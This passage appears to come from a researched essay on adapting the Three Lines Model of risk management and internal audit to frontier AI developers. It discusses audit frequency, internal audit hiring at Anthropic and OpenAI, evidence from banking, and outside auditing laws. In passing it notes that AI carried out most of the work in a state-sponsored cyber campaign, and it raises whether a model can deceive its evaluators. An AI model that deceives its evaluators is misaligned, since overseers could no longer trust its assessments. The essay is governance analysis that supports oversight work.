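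Under the mixed arrangement, two groups may duplicate work or each expect the other to follow up on a finding. Schuett recommends that everyone who provides assurance to a board use the same terms and risk thresholds and, where appropriate, submit a joint report. Otherwise the board might hear that the safety framework is effective without learning that the company has not implemented parts of it.

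### How often to audit

Auditors have to decide how often to update their plan and how often to examine each area. Updating the plan requires little beyond the chief audit executive's time. The IIA's standards require a new risk assessment at least once a year, and its guidance recommends reviewing it at least quarterly. Gomez and colleagues consider a yearly plan with regular updates the minimum for a frontier developer, since the risks can change within months. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that people were still closely directing cyberattacks that used its model. By November, it had disclosed a state-sponsored campaign in which AI did 80–90% of the work.

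The audits themselves take much more effort. The paper's sample plan allots 100 days to auditing tests for dangerous cyber capabilities, 100 to auditing safety filters and 80 to auditing incident response. If these are working days for one person, the three audits would take one auditor more than a year.

Auditors across industries typically examine high-risk areas once a year. Gomez and colleagues, using 2024 data from the research group Epoch AI, estimate that major model releases are about 110 days apart, or about 3.3 a year. Just before the next yearly audit, the latest findings would therefore concern a model roughly three releases old.

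A rapid review takes six to eight weeks. With 110 days between releases, auditors who started on the day of one release would finish 54 to 68 days before the next. That leaves time to fix some problems, although the review gives only limited assurance. However, the 110-day figure is old for this industry. If the interval were half as long, a yearly audit would span between six and seven releases, and an eight-week review would end a day after the next release.

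Yearly audits can still be useful for some purposes when a developer releases several models between them. An audit of who can approve a release may stay valid through several new models if the procedure doesn't change, while an audit of a particular model's filters may be out of date after the next release. Gomez and colleagues therefore think yearly audits best suit governance and stable systems. They would use quarterly audits selectively, for example after a serious incident or an unexpected jump in capabilities, because the same safety staff would have to answer the auditors' questions each time.

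Software could also check some controls continuously, for example by confirming that a monitoring system is recording what it should. This would catch problems sooner and require fewer interviews. But the software would be expensive to build, and somebody would have to audit it.

### Internal audit at Anthropic and OpenAI

When Schuett wrote, none of the frontier AI developers appeared to have an internal audit function. He relied on public information and presumably meant the AI labs themselves, since his earlier article found that the large technology companies all seemed to have one. At least two labs now have an internal audit function, though what it covers matters more than whether it exists. For example, an audit of financial controls might check that only authorized staff can change the software that records revenue, but it would not show whether a model can help someone build a weapon.

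Anthropic built up an internal audit team before it listed its shares in November 2026. Its undated job advertisement *Head of IT SOX* describes a post under a Head of Internal Audit, covering the computer systems on which financial reporting depends. SOX is the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a US law on corporate accounting. Anthropic's *Head of Business Controls* describes another internal audit post, which covers financial processes. The *Head of IT SOX* advertisement doesn't mention audits of model safety. Others in the team could still do them, but the advertisement gives no evidence that Anthropic has the kind of internal audit Schuett proposed.

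The job in the same advertisement raises a question about independence because it combines designing and implementing controls with testing them and reporting on compliance to the board and its audit committee. This conflicts with the IIA's rule that auditors don't give assurance on their own work. Companies preparing for a stock-market listing may find it convenient to combine these duties, but Anthropic would need to separate them if it later extended internal audit to AI risk.

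OpenAI appears to have wider plans. Its *Cybersecurity & Technology Audit Leader*, also undated, describes a new audit function it is building "from the ground up". The work includes model governance, responsible AI and human oversight, as well as cybersecurity and data. Its *Operations & Compliance Audit Leader* covers finance, operations and compliance. For the technology post, OpenAI asks for at least 12 years of relevant experience but accepts candidates who can learn quickly about AI risks, so it seems willing to train experienced auditors in AI.

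These are still plans in a job advertisement, and "model governance" could mean anything from keeping a list of models to checking tests for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI lists both posts under Finance. In the advertisements, it promises independence and mentions reporting to the board, but doesn't say whether the board appoints the head of audit and approves the audit plan, as the IIA requires.

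The auditors also need a board that can act on their findings. According to the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that Anthropic filed for its share offering, a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company can elect and remove a majority of the directors. The founders control 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the other directors. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, sits on the board, and the president, Daniela Amodei, chairs it.

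Auditors would therefore need to report to directors who don't also manage the company, and the trust can put such directors on the board. Those directors would still have to be willing to delay a profitable model because of an audit finding.

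## Evidence and objections

Companies have used the three lines for more than twenty years, but researchers have hardly studied whether the model reduces risk. Schuett considers the model effective if it helps a company reduce its risks to an acceptable level, keeps the board and management aware of the main ones, and helps the company comply with rules on risk. In 2023 he found no high-quality study of whether the whole model is effective by this definition. *Three Lines of Defence* (Davies and Zhivitskaya, 2018) had also described its effectiveness as untested in finance, where the model is most common.

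This is partly because researchers can't randomly assign governance structures to companies, and because the model is so flexible that two companies may both claim to use it and have little in common.

### Studies of parts of the model

Most of the evidence concerns internal audit. Schuett cites a survey by Carcello and colleagues (2020) of 37 chief audit executives at multinational companies in Germany, which compared audited business units with unaudited ones in the same company. Managers of the audited units perceived a greater decline in risk. Comparing units within one company is sensible because they share leadership. But perceived risk may fall simply because an audit reassures people. Auditors also tend to pick the riskiest units, where risk has the most room to fall.

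Andersen and colleagues (2022), whom Schuett also cites, found that among the 500 largest companies in Denmark, those that followed first- and second-line practices more closely tended to perform better financially. Financial performance is a poor measure of safety, especially at a company whose failures would mostly hurt other people. Profitable companies can also better afford risk managers, which may explain some of the correlation.

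*Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2012) comes closer to measuring risk itself. The study rated 72 American bank holding companies on the strength and independence of their risk management, using company filings that showed, for example, whether a bank had an officer in charge of risk across the whole company and how important that officer was. It measured tail risk, the danger of very large losses, as the average return on each bank's shares over the worst 5% of trading days in a year. Banks with stronger risk functions in 2005 and 2006 had lower tail risk and a smaller share of bad loans during the crisis years of 2007 and 2008.

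This is fairly good evidence that a strong second line goes with lower risk, but the cause is less clear. A bank that becomes more cautious may both hire stronger risk managers and take fewer risks. Ellul and Yerramilli ran further tests, which suggest that such changes in attitude don't explain the whole effect, but they concede that the two explanations are very hard to separate. Their main measure also covers only losses to a bank's own shareholders.

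Two studies help explain how the model works in practice, but neither fills the gap. For *How the three lines of defense can contribute to public firms' cybersecurity*, Héroux and Fortin (2024) interviewed 18 people at 13 listed companies, all of which used the three lines. They recorded which committees, procedures and working relationships involved each line, but not how much the companies used them or whether attacks became less damaging. In *Crossing the lines*, Fenelon, van Doorn and Scholten (2024) argue that organizations largely overlook how people's behavior affects the model.

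### Objections from banking

In *The "four lines of defence model" for financial institutions*, Arndorfer and Minto (2015) examined why banks with three lines still had scandals and near-bankruptcies. They found one weakness in the first line, two in the second and one in the third.

The first line has to control the same risks it takes to earn money. Banks have usually based pay on financial results, so a trader who follows the rules but brings in little revenue may be paid poorly. Before the financial crisis, the Swiss bank UBS accumulated large positions in securities backed by American mortgages. News of these positions did not reach top management, and general reports played them down. Arndorfer and Minto suggest smaller bonuses, paid only after employees meet a control objective.

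Second-line risk managers may formally report to the board, but they deal with senior management every day and can come to share the views of the people they oversee. They may also lack the skills to challenge the first line, which offers higher pay and employs more senior people. At the French bank Société Générale, the trader Jérôme Kerviel held unauthorized positions for more than a year. The back office and risk control departments noticed irregularities and made several inquiries, but Kerviel gave false answers and nobody challenged those answers forcefully enough.

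The third line depends on individual auditors recognizing where the danger is. UBS's auditors examined the critical mortgage desk and found weaknesses in its controls, but then took months to finish the report.

These cases are troubling for the model because it is best suited to fixing gaps in coverage, and neither looks like one. At Société Générale the right departments asked about the right trades, and at UBS the auditors chose the right desk to examine, so a clearer division of work would have changed little at either bank.

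For *The practice of Risk Oversight since the Global Financial Crisis*, Zhivitskaya (2015) studied the model by spending 17 weeks at two large financial firms and interviewing directors and staff. People in the second and third lines readily described themselves in those terms. First-line employees never did, and many didn't know what the phrase meant, although the model gives them the main responsibility for risk.

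Among other concerns, Zhivitskaya worries that no one really takes charge of a risk when several groups share responsibility for it. The British parliamentary commission that criticized blurred lines made a similar complaint, writing that the model had given banks a "wholly misplaced sense of security". It found that staff in risk, compliance and internal audit had lacked the status to challenge the front line.

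Another concern is cost. A director told Zhivitskaya that a bank could have somebody shadow every employee and every order, which would be safe but expensive and unpleasant. According to Risk.net's *The three lines of defence*, banks have found it costly to place risk controllers among front-office staff.

Information can also fail to pass between the lines. Risk managers may not realize that they see only what the first line chooses to show them. At the bank Zhivitskaya observed, some risk managers were supposed to spend time on the trading floor every week, but most of these said they couldn't always manage it.

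### Is poor implementation to blame?

Defenders of the model reply that these banks implemented it badly. *Whose Line Is It Anyway?*, a 2015 note by Daisley, McGuire and colleagues for the consultancy Oliver Wyman, describes a self-fulfilling prophecy in which firms adopt the model half-heartedly, get poor results and lose faith in it. Its warning signs include a team that claims to cover all three lines and guidance that is never written into job descriptions. Oliver Wyman advises companies on risk management, so it has an interest in arguing that firms should implement the model more thoroughly. Schuett, who does not have that interest, takes a similar position. He accepts that the criticisms identify real shortcomings but thinks they don't call the whole model into question.

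The reply that the model was poorly implemented may be right, but it can also be used to excuse any failure, because people who judge the implementation only after a scandal will always find something wrong with it. And if large, supervised banks struggle to implement the model well, that is a reason to expect less from it. A senior risk manager at a large American bank told Risk.net that the industry was about 80% of the way to a mature model, up from 30% three or four years earlier.

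A fair test would rate companies before anyone knows how they will fare. Researchers could use the consultants' own criteria, such as whether different teams agree on who does what, and whether the company regularly tests how well its second line challenges the first. If highly rated companies later suffered as many serious failures as similar companies with low ratings, the defenders would be wrong. Ellul and Yerramilli did roughly this for the second line by using ratings from before the crisis, and their result favors the defenders.

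Catastrophes at AI developers are too rare to use in a similar test, so the test would have to count less serious events, such as skipped evaluations or safeguards that failed after release. Developers would first have to disclose such events consistently.

### Four and five lines

Some critics would add to the model rather than replace it. Arndorfer and Minto propose a fourth line made up of external auditors and banking supervisors. Banks already had both, so the proposal mainly changes how these two groups work with internal audit. All three would share what they find, under rules on who may see which information. Supervisors could then use the internal auditors' knowledge of the bank, and external auditors could learn what worries the supervisors. Arndorfer and Minto warn that this could backfire if information flows poorly, or if people behave worse because they have to disclose more.

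The "five lines of assurance" model, which Schuett associates with Leech and Hanlon (2016), counts the chief executive's team and the board as lines. Treliant's *Management and Board as Lines of Defense* makes a similar proposal for banks, on the grounds that executives and directors set a bank's attitude to risk. The model's name is easy to confuse with "five lines of defense", which Vousinas (2021) uses in *Beyond the three lines of defense* for a model that adds external audit.

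Schuett reports two objections from Davies and Zhivitskaya: more lines would overcomplicate the model, and neither firms nor regulators currently want structural changes. The lack of demand doesn't mean the changes would fail. A better argument against them is that each new line gives everyone else another group to rely on, which diffuses responsibility further. Calling the board a line also doesn't give it better information. The fourth line would add more, because it brings in people the company does not employ.

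### From banks to AI developers

Schuett doubts that evidence from other industries would tell us much about AI companies, even if there were more of it, because these companies focus on research and AI has so many uses that its risks are broader than those of most products. He thinks the companies should ask how to implement the Three Lines Model well rather than whether it works in general. The next two objections, about outsiders and about competition, are the author's own inferences.

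The IIA's *Three Lines Model* is meant to help an organization achieve its objectives, which can include protecting the public, but the board sets the limit on risk. Suppose a board accepts a 1% chance that its new model will enable a catastrophic cyberattack. All three lines could do their jobs perfectly, and internal audit would truthfully report that the risk was within the limit. The people harmed by an attack would have had no part in setting that limit. In banking, supervisors set some limits on the public's behalf, such as the minimum capital a bank must hold against losses, but AI developers have largely written their own limits in their safety frameworks.

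An AI developer that adopts the model voluntarily also risks falling behind competitors that don't pay for three lines. Banks don't face this risk from domestic rivals when a regulator requires every bank in the country to have them.

Pay can put the same pressure on the second and third lines. At an insurer Zhivitskaya observed, internal auditors' bonuses depended only on their personal performance, so that they wouldn't lose money by uncovering a serious problem. The insurer later extended this to the second line. One senior employee disliked the change because they believed risk managers should help the company make better decisions and share in the results. If an AI developer pays its auditors and risk managers partly in shares, they too would profit from a successful release. The board could pay them differently, but the Three Lines Model doesn't require it to.

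The transfer is harder still because the risks are new. Banks have long records of loan losses, so auditors can compare forecasts with what happened, but nobody has such records for catastrophes caused by AI. Even with their records, banks did poorly before 2008. Ellul and Yerramilli mention the explanation that managers judged risk by past experience and neglected events that seemed unlikely. They also found that banks with high tail risk in the Russian crisis of 1998 had weaker risk functions over the following decade than other banks. If AI developers behave similarly, a near miss may not prompt the worst of them to improve.

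Directors may struggle with the subject as well. One participant told Héroux and Fortin that a person almost has to work in information technology to ask a good question about cybersecurity, and that boards are embarrassed to try. Good questions about whether an AI model can deceive its evaluators are probably no easier to ask.

But if evidence from banks applies poorly to AI developers, so does the unfavorable evidence. Some researchers join AI developers because they worry about the technology, and they may be quicker to report a danger than a trader whose bonus depends on hiding it.

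### Outside auditors

Everyone in the three lines usually works for the company. Zhivitskaya points out that even with separate reporting lines to board committees, all the units ultimately report to the chief executive, so they may be less independent than they look. Davies and Zhivitskaya note that banks' controls receive little external validation.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues for outside auditors who check developers' claims about safety and security, using deep but secure access to non-public information. It proposes four assurance levels to show readers how much an audit establishes. The lowest is a time-limited audit of a system, and the highest is continuous verification that can withstand deception. Société Générale's controllers could not withstand deception when Kerviel lied to them. According to the paper, even the best current outside assessments of AI lack features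 standard in older industries, including extensive use of non-public information.

Outside audits could also help people who never deal with the developer. According to a commentary in Fortune (2026) on the proposed FRONTIER Act, insurers currently have no trusted third party to help them evaluate catastrophic AI risks. With independent verification, they could start selling cover, and they would then have financial reasons to care about a developer's safeguards.

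Developers are more reserved. The Frontier Model Forum, their industry body, says third-party assessments may build confidence in safety claims and add expertise, but recommends them only "where appropriate". This wording lets a developer avoid an unwanted assessment by judging it inappropriate.

People also disagree about who may call themselves an independent auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complains that the White House Accord requires outside assessment but doesn't define who is qualified, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm could help design a developer's controls and then approve them, or agree to a scope so narrow that it leaves out the main risks. Desai wants assessors to disclose their commercial relationships, use defined criteria and undergo independent quality reviews, with accreditation where appropriate. Desai runs Schellman, which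 sells accredited AI assurance and would gain from such rules. The criticism of the Accord is still correct, but accreditation could keep out capable research groups that have never worked as auditors. Desai acknowledges that technical evaluators and assurance professionals each have knowledge the other lacks.

California has gone further than the Accord in answering these questions. In September 2026 its governor signed two bills on outside audits, CIO Dive reports. SB 813 sets out how verification organizations can assess whether AI systems comply with state law, and AB 1405 creates a registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity. The state will set the qualifications for verification organizations, according to ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework*. But a California Assembly committee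 document defines the audits as examinations of an AI system or model, so an auditor could complete one without asking whether the developer's risk managers can challenge its researchers, or what its board knows.

California's main law on frontier AI, SB 53 of 2025, lets companies design their own risk management but requires them to disclose how it works. It also gives government bodies powers to verify what the companies say. In a Carnegie Endowment report, *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) call the law a critical first step and say the state needs to strengthen its system for evaluating AI. One of the report's writers has since joined Anthropic, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI.

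Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that without a robust requirement for third-party verification, the state may end up enforcing SB 53 only in fairly egregious cases. A draft of the bill had contained a section on independent audits, according to Stanford Law School's *AI Life Cycle Core Principles Framework Scoring Analysis* (2025).

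Outside auditors can also fail. Banks had them before 2008, and Zhivitskaya quotes a 2012 assessment that closely links the failures of financial firms to lapses in the oversight of their external auditors. The value of an audit also depends heavily on who receives the findings. New York's RAISE Act requires developers to describe how they use third parties, but *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime* points out that they don't have to commission an independent assessment or share the results of one with regulators. If only the company sees an auditor's report, the public still depends on the company's board to act on it.
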